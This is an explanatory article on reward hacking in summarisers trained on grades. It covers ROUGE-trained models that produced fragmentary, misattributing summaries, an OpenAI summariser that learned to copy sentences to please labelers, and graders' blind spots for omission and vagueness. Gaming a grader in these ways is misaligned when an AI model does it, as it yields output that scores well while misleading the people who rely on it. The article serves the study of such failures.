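# Summaries that please graders without reflecting the source: how language models trained on feedback learn to score well

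## Faithful summaries, graders and training on grades

Automatic summarisation means using a computer to turn a long text into a shorter one that keeps its main content. The usual tool is a language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model can learn the task by imitating summaries that people wrote. It can also learn from grades. The model produces summaries, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

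The simplest grader is a formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Human raters can compare summaries, and a reward model is a separate model that learns from such comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. A checker estimates whether the source (the text to summarise) supports a given statement. A language-model judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare outputs.

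None of these measures exactly what people want from a summary. Training favors whatever raises the score, including changes that leave the summary no better or make it worse. The model may copy sentences, write sentences with almost no content, leave out important material or add claims that the source does not support. Raising the score without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

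### Support, coverage and faithfulness

A statement counts as supported when the source entails it, meaning that if the source is right, the statement must be right too. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to define labels for the individual sentences of a summary. Let $D$ be the source document, $s$ the sentence and $E$ world knowledge from outside the document, and read $D \vDash s$ as "D implies s".

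- Explicitly supported: $D \vDash s$, and every event, relation and state in $s$ has an equivalent in $D$.
- Implicitly supported: $D \vDash s$, but the reader has to infer some part of it.
- Contradicting: $D \vDash \neg s$, so the document implies that the sentence is false.
- Fabricated: $D$ implies neither $s$ nor its opposite, and adding $E$ does not establish $s$ either.
- Out-Dependent: $D$ alone does not imply $s$, but $D$ and $E$ together do.

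For example, the last label applies to a model's summary of a news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus. According to the article, Nicklaus had six green jackets by 1986. The model wrote in its summary that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. This is true, but readers can infer it from the article only if they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket. Ding and colleagues gave this label to about 9% of the 2,044 sentences they labelled.

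Support therefore differs from truth. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a passage states that water has a smell, so the claim "water is odorless" is true of the world but unfaithful to the passage. The paper also notes that researchers use the word "hallucination" for both false claims about the world and departures from the source. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) divides departures from the source into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. Intrinsic errors misuse material from the source, for instance by giving one person another's job, while extrinsic errors add material that the source lacks.

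Researchers disagree about whether true additions do any harm. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are true and improve the summary, though more than 90% of the extrinsic additions in their sample were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the material their summarisers added was true and could give useful background. The strict rule, which counts a true statement as unsupported if the source does not entail it, works better for studying what training does to a summariser. A grader that accepts outside truths cannot distinguish information the model took from the source from information it already had.

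Coverage is how much of the source's important content a summary contains, and it can be scored separately from support. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters score summaries of Reddit posts on both, using seven-point scales. For accuracy, a summary with any statement absent from the post, however small, could get at most 5. For coverage, a summary that lacked one important piece of information got a 4. A summary can score perfectly for accuracy and badly for coverage. *LOOMSUM* (2026), on summarising long documents that mix text and tables, describes outputs that made only statements supported by the source but omitted the four claims about foreign exchange that the human-written summary emphasised.

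A faithful summary contains only what the source supports and does not distort the source's main content, tone or certainty. A summary can still mislead through omission or emphasis even if the source supports every statement in it.

Even copying from the source does not guarantee a faithful summary. An extractive summary takes its wording from the source, usually in whole sentences, while an abstractive one restates the content in new words. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, asked people to look for problems in 1,600 extractive summaries, made by 16 systems from 100 news articles. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Some copied sentences had lost the words that made their meaning clear. From the source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple", a summary might keep only "He eats an apple", which is true if "he" is John, but the summary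 doesn't say who "he" is. A further 4.9% of the summaries misled readers in some other way, such as by selecting one-sided content. Taking the first three sentences of the article caused the fewest problems. Two procedures that chose the sentences or fragments with the highest word overlap with a human-written summary caused the most. This suggests that selecting text for a high score can make summaries less faithful, even when no system is trained on that score.

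### Four summaries of one source

An invented example shows where the graders part ways. The source has three sentences:

> Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs. Dana Price, the council's engineer, had warned that the bridge might not carry heavy lorries safely through another winter. Tom Reed, a baker on the north bank, said the closure could ruin the shops there.

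Here are four summaries of it:

- Paraphrase: "Harwick will shut the Mill Lane bridge for repairs after engineer Dana Price cautioned that heavy lorries might not be safe on it for another winter, though a north-bank baker said the closure could ruin nearby shops."
- Copy: "Harwick town council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs."
- Swapped name: the paraphrase again, with "engineer Tom Reed" in place of "engineer Dana Price".
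- Vague: "A council made a decision about a bridge."

Only the paraphrase is both accurate and reasonably complete. The copy omits the reason for the closure and the objection to it. The swapped name is an intrinsic error. The source fully supports the vague sentence, but that sentence covers almost none of the source. The table shows whether we can expect each grader to score these three weaker summaries clearly below the paraphrase.

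| Grader | Copy | Swapped name | Vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap formula | Depends on the wording of the human-written summary | Hardly | Yes |
| Human rater | Yes, if coverage counts | Only after checking the source | Yes |
| Reward model | If its raters did | Usually | If its training data included such cases |
| Support checker | No | Yes, when it works | No |
| Language-model judge | If the prompt asks about omissions | Usually | If the prompt asks about omissions |

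The swapped name changes two words out of 37, so it barely changes a score based on shared words. Maynez and colleagues give a real example from an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary said that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had been elected mayor, and it still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, a standard count of shared words. An accurate summary of the same article scored 66.7. The formula ranked the two correctly but gave substantial credit to a summary with the wrong first name, party and outcome.

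Human raters can separate all four if they have the source and take the time to use it. A rater who sees only the summaries can't catch the swapped name, because that sentence is as fluent as the paraphrase. Careful raters also disagree. In one sample, the researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' project agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. A reward model's scores reflect both what its raters noticed and what they missed. The team tested two reward models on summaries edited to reverse people's roles, and they scored the original higher 92.9% and 97.2% of the time, so a reward model can detect a swapped name.

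A support checker has the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the word-overlap formula. It is designed to catch the wrong name, but not to penalize the copy or the vague sentence. Checkers also make mistakes. On sentences with clear labels, Ding and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy (where guessing gives 50%) of 60.8% for MiniCheck 7B, a purpose-built checker, and 82.5% for GPT-5 with their definitions in its prompt. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences.

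A language-model judge's grades depend heavily on its prompt. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) prints the full instructions for a judge used in production on AI-written clinical notes. Under these instructions, information that is in the transcript but missing from the note is not an error, and the judge must not flag it. A note as empty as the sentence about the bridge would therefore contain nothing to flag.

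### How training on a grade works

Training of this kind starts from a model that can already summarise passably, usually because it has learned to imitate human examples. Researchers call the model a policy, since it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. In each round, the policy generates summaries of some sources and the grader scores each one. The training program then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly before the next round, so that high-scoring summaries become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

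The bridge example can be carried through one round. Suppose the policy happened to generate all four summaries and the grader is a support checker. It gives the copy and the vague sentence 0.99 each, the paraphrase 0.80, because rewording leaves more room for doubt, and the swapped name 0.20. (The scores are invented.) GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a widely used method that compares each output with the others in its group. As Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Rubric Dropout*, it computes for each output an advantage

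$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $R_i$ is the score of output $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Here $\mu$ is 0.745 and $\sigma$ about 0.324. The swapped name gets an advantage of −1.68 and becomes rarer, which is what the developers wanted. The paraphrase gets +0.17. The copy and the vague sentence get +0.76 each, more than four times the push. Over many rounds the policy would drift towards copying and vagueness, although the checker made no mistake about support in any of the four cases.

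Two other common methods are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO limits how far one update can move the policy from its recent version. DPO adjusts the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, without a separate reward model. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that DPO can also push a policy into a grader's blind spots.

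When the grade comes from a reward model, that model needs training first. Stiennon and colleagues showed people two summaries of the same post, recorded which one they preferred, and trained the reward model to minimise

$$\text{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_0,\,y_1,\,i)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_i) - r_\theta(x,y_{1-i})\big)\right]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the post, $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the two summaries, and $i$ is the index (0 or 1) of the summary the person preferred, so $y_i$ is the winner and $y_{1-i}$ the loser. $D$ here is the collection of human judgments, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The reward model, with parameters $\theta$, gives each pair of post and summary a single score $r_\theta(x,y)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ (unrelated to the standard deviation above) turns the difference between two scores into a probability.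 If the winner's score is 2 higher than the loser's, the model in effect gives the human choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it is 2 lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

The formula uses only the differences between scores and has no term for faithfulness. If raters don't notice swapped names in summaries, their ratings won't train the reward model to score those summaries lower.

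The policy then trains on this score minus a correction:

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

$R(x,y)$ is the full reward. $\pi^{\text{RL}}_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability of summary $y$ given post $x$ under the policy in training, which has parameters $\phi$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the starting model. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, or training on rewards, and "SFT" for supervised fine-tuning, the earlier imitation stage. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. In the main runs $\beta$ is 0.05, so a summary that has become 100 times more likely than it was at the start loses $0.05 \times \log 100$, or about 0.23 points. The correction is called a KL penalty because the average of the log ratio over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,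 a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps outputs similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores are most trustworthy. The penalty does not correct errors in the scores themselves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that it had about the same effect on true quality as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

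### Telling reward hacking from error

The sign of reward hacking is a training score that rises while a held-out measure falls or stands still. A held-out measure is a measure of quality not used in training, such as fresh human ratings, a stronger judge or a count of unsupported statements. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the training score isn't enough, because the grader's own score is sure to rise whether the model has improved or has only learned the grader's quirks. In a harmless case from the same paper, adding expert-written criteria to the reward slightly raised an outside judge's score, from 0.6369 to 0.6475.

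Gao and colleagues measured this harmful pattern in detail. Because human ratings are expensive, they used one large reward model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They had it label pairs of outputs, trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the proxies. As optimisation went on, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For one method, the curve fitted $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $R$ is the gold score, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data (this $\beta$ is not the penalty coefficient). This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, after which further optimisation lowers the gold score.

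More human comparisons raise the limit, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. When data is the bottleneck, increasing $M$ from a thousand to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the gain by only about 40%.

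The same divergence appears with language-model judges. Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions, using a cheap judge for the reward and a stronger judge from another company only for measurement. The cheap judge's score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The size of the gap proves little, because one judge may be harsher. But a constant difference in harshness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. Yang and colleagues concede that the stronger judge's own errors could change as the model's style changes, and the comparison can't rule this out.

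A held-out measure also has to test for qualities that the training reward misses. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on lists of criteria for medical and science answers, then had a panel of three stronger judges apply the same lists. With a weak training judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that the whole panel rejected grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger training judge removed most of that problem. Yet when judges rated the answers without the lists, they preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less factually correct and less concise. For a summariser whose reward comes from a support checker, a better support checker is therefore a poor held-out measure, and coverage would be more informative.

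An error in a summary does not by itself show that a model learned to exploit its grader. In Maynez and colleagues' study, more than 70% of one-sentence summaries contained material that the article did not support. But the models had no grade to exploit, because they had learned by imitating journalists' summaries, which often included facts missing from the article. Ding and colleagues found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. That is an error rate for a finished model, and it cannot show where the errors came from without a comparison across training. A grader that gives a bad summary a high mark is flawed, but showing that training exploits the flaw takes a further experiment.

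In one experiment in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) rewarded a summariser using a classifier that judged whether a summary was faithful to an article. The classifier's training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, so its scores for shorter ones were untested. After training, more than 90% of the summariser's outputs were at most two tokens long. These could technically pass as supported by the article, but they were useless as summaries.

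Meeting the test does not show that a model intends to deceive anyone. The training update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, whatever made them score well, and the model needs no plan or representation of the grader for this to happen. Pang and colleagues produced this effect in a tiny network that filled in Sudoku grids. Its reward model had learned from data in which a few mislabelled grids all ended in 7. After training, about 85% of the network's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, yet the reward was above 0.8 out of 1.

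The gold score can rise and then fall even without training. In best-of-n sampling, a program draws many outputs from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues saw this pattern as the number of draws grew, and the formula with the peak at $\alpha/2\beta$ describes exactly this case. Wang and colleagues argue that more capable models can come to treat the grader as something to manipulate. Scores would rise and fall the same way whether or not a model did this, so evidence for the claim has to come from something other than the scores.

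## The 2017 summariser trained on word overlap

ROUGE, the formula that gave 45.7 points to the summary about "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", counts the words a summary shares with a reference, a summary of the same source written by a person. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE* to save labour, because judging summaries by hand for one large evaluation would take more than 3,000 hours, while a program can count shared words almost at once. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), at the software company Salesforce, used ROUGE as a training reward. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, they reported that the model with the best ROUGE-1 score wrote the summaries that people found hardest to read.

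### How ROUGE counts

ROUGE-1 counts single words. Take this invented pair:

- Reference: "The council will close the Mill Lane bridge for repairs."
- Summary: "The council will shut the bridge."

Five of the summary's six words also occur in the ten-word reference: "the" (twice), "council", "will" and "bridge". Precision is the matching share of the summary, recall is the matching share of the reference, and F1 combines the two:

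$$P = \frac{5}{6} \approx 0.83, \qquad R = \frac{5}{10} = 0.50, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = 0.625$$

Papers usually multiply the result by 100, which makes it 62.5. "Shut" earns nothing, although it means the same as "close".

ROUGE-2 applies the same arithmetic to pairs of adjacent words. The summary has five pairs, the reference has nine, and they share two ("the council" and "council will"), so F1 is 0.29. ROUGE-L uses the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Here that list is "the council will the bridge", so F1 is again 0.625. None of these calculations uses the source.

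Lin shows the effect of word order with the reference "police killed the gunman". The table gives F1 scores for two of Lin's test sentences, followed by two invented ones.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police kill the gunman | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| The gunman kill police | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The gunman killed police | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Officers shot the attacker dead | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.22 |

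"The gunman kill police" reverses the facts but gets the same ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores as the correct sentence, "police kill the gunman". Changing "kill" to "killed" in the reversed sentence gives it a perfect ROUGE-1 score. ROUGE-L scores both reversed sentences lower than the correct one, but still more than twice as high as an accurate paraphrase.

Lin justified the measure by its agreement with human judges. For 100-word summaries of single documents from a 2002 evaluation, the systems' average ROUGE scores correlated with the judges' average scores at 0.95 or higher. The agreement was much weaker for summaries of several documents, with ROUGE-L at only 0.49 to 0.56 on the 2001 data. The judges scored content coverage by comparing each summary with a human-written one, so even the high correlations give little evidence of whether the source supported the summaries. The systems also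 predated Lin's paper, so agreement on their outputs could not show what would happen once a model was trained to raise the score.

### Three ways to train one summariser

Paulus and colleagues used CNN/Daily Mail, a collection of news articles whose published highlights serve as reference summaries. They trained on 287,113 articles and tested on 11,490. On average, the model had to turn 632 tokens into 53. It was a recurrent neural network, an older type of language model, and at each step it could generate a word or copy one from the article.

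Paulus and colleagues compared three training objectives. The standard one, maximum likelihood, teaches the model to predict each word of the reference summary from the article and the reference's earlier words. They saw two drawbacks. During training the model always continues the reference's text, but in use it continues its own, so errors accumulate. Likelihood training also rewards only the reference's wording, though many other summaries would be acceptable.

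Reinforcement learning replaces word-by-word prediction with a score for the whole summary. For each article the model writes one summary, $\hat{y}$, by taking the likeliest word at every step, and another, $y^s$, by drawing words at random according to their probabilities. Each gets a reward $r$, which is its ROUGE-L score against the reference. Training then minimises

$$L_{rl} = \big(r(\hat{y}) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_{t}\log p(y^s_t \mid y^s_1,\ldots,y^s_{t-1},x)$$

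where $x$ is the article and the sum is the log probability of the random summary. Suppose that summary scores 0.45 and the other one 0.40. The factor in front is then −0.05, so the model lowers the loss by making the random summary more likely. If the random summary had scored worse, the same update would have made it less likely.

The third objective mixes the two:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{rl} + (1-\gamma)L_{ml}$$

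Here $L_{ml}$ is the likelihood loss and $\gamma$ is 0.9984. The losses differ in size, so the 0.16% weight on likelihood doesn't measure its share of the training. Paulus and colleagues added the likelihood loss because, they warned, a model could game a measure like ROUGE, raising the score without writing more readable or relevant summaries.

To check, they had crowd workers rate summaries of 100 test articles. Five workers scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the article's important parts). The workers saw the article but not which model had written each summary.

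| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Pure reinforcement learning raised ROUGE-1 by 2.86 points and cut readability by 2.58. Relevance also fell, although ROUGE is meant to reward summaries that capture the important content. Both models trained on ROUGE started from the best likelihood-trained model, so the comparison isolates the effect of the further training. The rewarded score rose while two measures not used in training fell, which is good evidence of reward hacking.

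The paper gives no margins of error, but a follow-up from Salesforce, *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018), offers a rough guide. It also had five people rate 100 summaries per model, and its 95% intervals for readability were between ±0.16 and ±0.19. By that standard, the drop to 4.18 is far too large to be chance, but the mixture's advantage of 0.28 over likelihood training is much less certain.

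The choice of ROUGE variant also affected how the summaries went wrong. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

### The Jenson Button summaries

One test article was about the Formula 1 driver Jenson Button, who missed the Bahrain Grand Prix because a fault kept his McLaren from reaching the start line. The article also reported that Lewis Hamilton had out-qualified and finished ahead of his Mercedes team-mate, Nico Rosberg, at every race that season. The reference summary includes both facts.

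The summary from pure reinforcement learning scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, the highest of the three. It opens with two accurate sentences taken almost word for word from the article, then continues: "Button has out-qualified. Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain. Lewis Hamilton has." After several more fragments, it ends with "In." and "And." as separate sentences. Read together, the fragments attribute Hamilton's results to Button, including finishing ahead of Rosberg in a race that Button never started.

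ROUGE-L takes account of word order, but breaking a sentence into fragments like these can still raise the score under Lin's method for summaries of several sentences. The method compares each reference sentence with every summary sentence separately and pools the matches. The reference's sentence about Hamilton and Rosberg has 17 words. "Button has out-qualified" matches two of them, "Finished ahead of Nico Rosberg at Bahrain" matches six more, "Lewis Hamilton has" adds another two, and the final "And" adds one, for a total of eleven. If the three longer fragments had been a single sentence, they would have matched eight words instead of ten, because "Lewis Hamilton" would have come too late to count. Paulus and colleagues don't specify which version of ROUGE-L they used as the reward, so this is only a possible explanation for the fragments.

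The other two summaries read better but also contain errors. The likelihood-trained model, with a ROUGE-1 of 41.58, placed Button in Azerbaijan "for the first time since 2013", although according to the reference Formula 1 would debut there the following season. The mixture scored 44.00 and included the line "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", but in the article the 11 races are those since Hamilton and Rosberg collided in Belgium the year before.

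All three summaries contain a false statement, including the one from the model never trained on ROUGE, so this example can't show that the reward caused the confusion between Button and Hamilton. The evidence that the reward caused the fragments is stronger, because Paulus and colleagues report that short, truncated sentences near the end were the most common readability problem in the reinforcement-learning summaries.

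### What the mixed objective left unmeasured

The likelihood loss helped because it depends on how probable each word is given the words before it. Journalists' highlights rarely end in "In. And.", so training the model to predict those highlights as well discourages such endings. The likelihood loss works much like a KL penalty, with human-written references in place of the starting model.

Neither part of the mixture checks a finished sentence against the article. "Button was his team mate" is grammatical and uses words that belong in a racing report. Human raters who noticed a false statement might have marked the summary down for relevance, but nobody counted unsupported statements. The ratings show that the mixture avoided the damage to readability, but not whether it made more or fewer factual errors than likelihood training alone.

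Kryściński and colleagues addressed a different weakness, copying. Only 29% of the four-word sequences in the 2017 mixed model's summaries did not appear in the article, compared with 81% in the human-written ones. The researchers added a reward for new three-word sequences and scaled it by length so that the model could not gain it by writing very short summaries. The share of new four-word sequences rose to 47%. However, a false phrase can score as highly for novelty as a good paraphrase. As a baseline, the researchers inserted random words into summaries, which also raised the novelty score slightly. Their human raters again scored only readability and relevance.

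### ROUGE in 2025 and 2026

ROUGE is still widely used. *References Matter* (2025) surveyed summarisation papers from three language-technology conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 79% of the papers used ROUGE. In research on summarising speech, other measures became more common from 2020 to 2024, but *Summarizing Speech* (2025) reports that their growth then levelled off.

ROUGE's reputation has fallen much more than its use. One problem is that people summarise the same text in very different words. In *References Matter*, human-written summaries of news articles averaged a ROUGE-L of only 28.5 when scored against other people's summaries of the same articles. Changing the reference summary could also change which system ranked higher. Across 20 systems, rankings based on different single references had an average correlation of 0.51 for ROUGE-1, where 1 would mean identical rankings.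 The figure was 0.86 for BLEURT, a measure that uses a trained language model.

The same paper tested the original CNN/Daily Mail highlights, the kind of text the 2017 model was trained to match. It scored them against ten newly written summaries per article, and they did worse on word-overlap measures than the outputs of almost every system. A model can therefore earn a high reward for resembling a poor reference summary.

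As models improve, comparing their outputs with human-written references becomes harder to justify. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues that the comparison makes no sense if the output is expected to be better than human work. In *References Matter*, people typically rated language models' summaries higher than human-written ones, and ROUGE had little or no correlation with the ratings of the models' summaries. OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project had already found that ROUGE stopped tracking human preferences as its models improved. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-ReSum*, also report weak or negative correlations with human judgments across seven datasets, though they focus on evaluation without references, which ROUGE normally requires.

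Some researchers still train on ROUGE, but they usually limit what the model can do to raise it. *LexLattice* (2026) uses the average of three ROUGE scores to train a system that selects whole paragraphs and cuts the result to a fixed length. This system cannot assemble a sentence like "Button has out-qualified". In *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) combined ROUGE with rewards for matching the sources' topics and for keeping to a target length. They added the length reward after early trials produced summaries up to five times too long.

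In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models to answer open-ended questions rather than write summaries, using ROUGE-L as the reward with only a KL penalty beside it. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5. The share scoring at least 4 fell from 53.2% to 40.7% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 38.9% to 8.8% for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Human raters, who assessed only the larger model, saw a slight improvement, from 37.8% to 41.7%, even though its rate of repeated word pairs had nearly doubled. The reward rose by only about 0.05 during training. Because the models had barely learned to raise their ROUGE scores, a weak training signal may explain the poor answers better than successful gaming does.

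## The 2019 OpenAI summariser that copied whole sentences

Human judgment is the obvious replacement for ROUGE. People can tell a garbled summary from a readable one without a reference summary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes a summariser that OpenAI trained on people's choices between summaries. Most of its summaries were accurate, but it made them by copying sentences from the source. The hired labelers who made the choices preferred these copies to human-written summaries, though the researchers did not.

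### Learning from choices among four summaries

The policy started as the 774-million-parameter version of the language model GPT-2. It had learned to predict text from the web but had not been trained specifically to summarise. The researchers gave it Reddit posts and articles from CNN/Daily Mail, the news collection also used in the 2017 work. After each text, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read" that often introduces a summary. The model then continued the text with up to 75 tokens.

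Labelers working through the data company Scale AI read each text with four possible summaries and picked the best. The reward model learned to predict their picks. It gives each summary $y_i$ of a text $x$ a score $r(x,y_i)$ and turns the four scores into probabilities:

$$p_b = \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}$$

Here $b$ is the summary the labeler picked, and training raises the logarithm of $p_b$. If all four scores are equal, each summary has a probability of 0.25. If the chosen summary scores 2 and the others score 0, its probability is 0.71.

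The researchers then trained the policy on this score minus a light KL penalty. They scaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's summaries. On that scale, the penalty for a summary that had become 1,000 times more likely than at the start was about 0.21 points on Reddit and 0.69 on news.

Labeling continued during training so that the reward model could also learn from the policy's newer summaries. The training program retrained the reward model 19 times. The main models used 60,000 labels each. One variant used the same number of labels, but all of them were for the starting model's summaries. Labelers preferred the main model to this variant on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles.

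Collecting labels this way made quality control harder. Labelers typically had to return labels within about half an hour, and the researchers often didn't discover that label quality had slipped until a training run had finished.

### Copies that beat human-written summaries

Ziegler and colleagues call the resulting models "smart copiers". OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post announcing the work, lists the share of sentences in each model's summaries that did not appear in the source. The copying rates below are 100% minus that share. The researchers also read 30 summaries per model from each dataset and counted one as accurate if the source supported every statement in it.

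| Summaries from | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Model trained on human choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Supervised model (trained on reference summaries) | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Supervised model, then human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
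| People (the reference summaries) | 1% | 3% | not counted | not counted |

The first two rows show the same model before and after training, so training caused the jump in copying. The sample was only thirty summaries, and the researchers were judging their own models, but the gaps between the copying model and the supervised one are too wide to be chance. The supervised model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or merging sentences in ways that made the result false.

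For the preference tests, three labelers compared two summaries of each of 1,024 texts, and the majority decided.

| Comparison | Share won by the first, Reddit | Share won by the first, news |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on human choices, against starting model | 96% | 91% |
| Model trained on human choices, against supervised model | 97% | 80% |
| Model trained on human choices, against human-written summaries | 96% | 84% |
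| Model trained on human choices, against first three sentences | 45% | 40% |
| First three sentences, against human-written summaries | 97% | 89% |

Researchers call the first three sentences of a text the lead-3 baseline. This baseline uses no model, yet labelers slightly preferred it to the trained summariser. The difference may not mean much, because variation between training runs could be as large. On Reddit, labelers preferred a model trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, which the researchers attributed to noise. Still, 60,000 labels had clearly not produced a summariser that labelers preferred to the opening lines of the text.

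The model sometimes skipped the opening of the text. Its summaries began with the text's first three words 28.3% of the time on Reddit and 77.6% on news. For Reddit posts that started with a word like "hi" or "okay", the figure fell to 0.2%. For news articles with a colon in the first three words, as in "Fully charged: The new scheme…", it fell to 1.4%. The starting model skipped such openings too, so the skipping isn't evidence that the labelers taught the model which sentences matter.

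ROUGE, which was not used in this training, ranked the systems differently. On news, the copying model scored 37.4 on ROUGE-1, well above the starting model's 28.4 but below the supervised model's 39.5 and lead-3's 40.4.

### Copying as the easiest way to be accurate

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to penalise summaries that contained information missing from the text, but did not tell them to penalise copying.

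About one in five of the starting model's summaries was accurate. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 82% of sets of four would contain at most one accurate summary. When the starting model copied from the source, its summary was accurate, so a careful labeler would tend to pick it. The reward model would then learn to score copied text highly, and the policy would copy more.

Later work confirms that copying makes summaries more accurate. In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) trained four versions of a summariser on human-written examples, varying how much wording the examples borrowed from their sources. They did nothing else to make the summariser faithful. On a headline-writing dataset, the version that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges rated its output faithful 72% of the time. The version that copied most took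 87% of its words from the source, and judges rated its output faithful 89% of the time.

Ladhak and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare any system claimed to be more faithful with a plain one that copies as much. They found that two published methods owed most of their gains to extra copying. For the 2019 summariser, the natural comparison is lead-3, which only copies the first three sentences of the source and needs no training.

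A summary can be accurate without copying its source. For each article, Ladhak and colleagues also used the human verdicts to pick the most reworded faithful summary from the four versions' outputs. Of the verdicts on these summaries, 98% were "faithful", although only 64% of the words came from the source. Labelers who checked carefully could have rewarded paraphrases like these, but the 2019 starting model rarely wrote an accurate summary of any kind.

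### Copying as the quickest thing to check

A preference for accuracy explains why labelers chose copies over a weak model's inventions, but not why they chose copies over human-written summaries 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. According to OpenAI, the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate, and better than the copies at capturing the overall message. If so, a labeler who cared only about accuracy had no reason to prefer the copy, and one who also cared about the main points had a reason to reject it.

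The researchers' other explanation is that some labelers were checking for copying itself. A labeler can verify a copied sentence just by finding it in the text, but has to understand and compare both versions to verify a paraphrase. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it", and adds that labelers want to work as quickly as possible.

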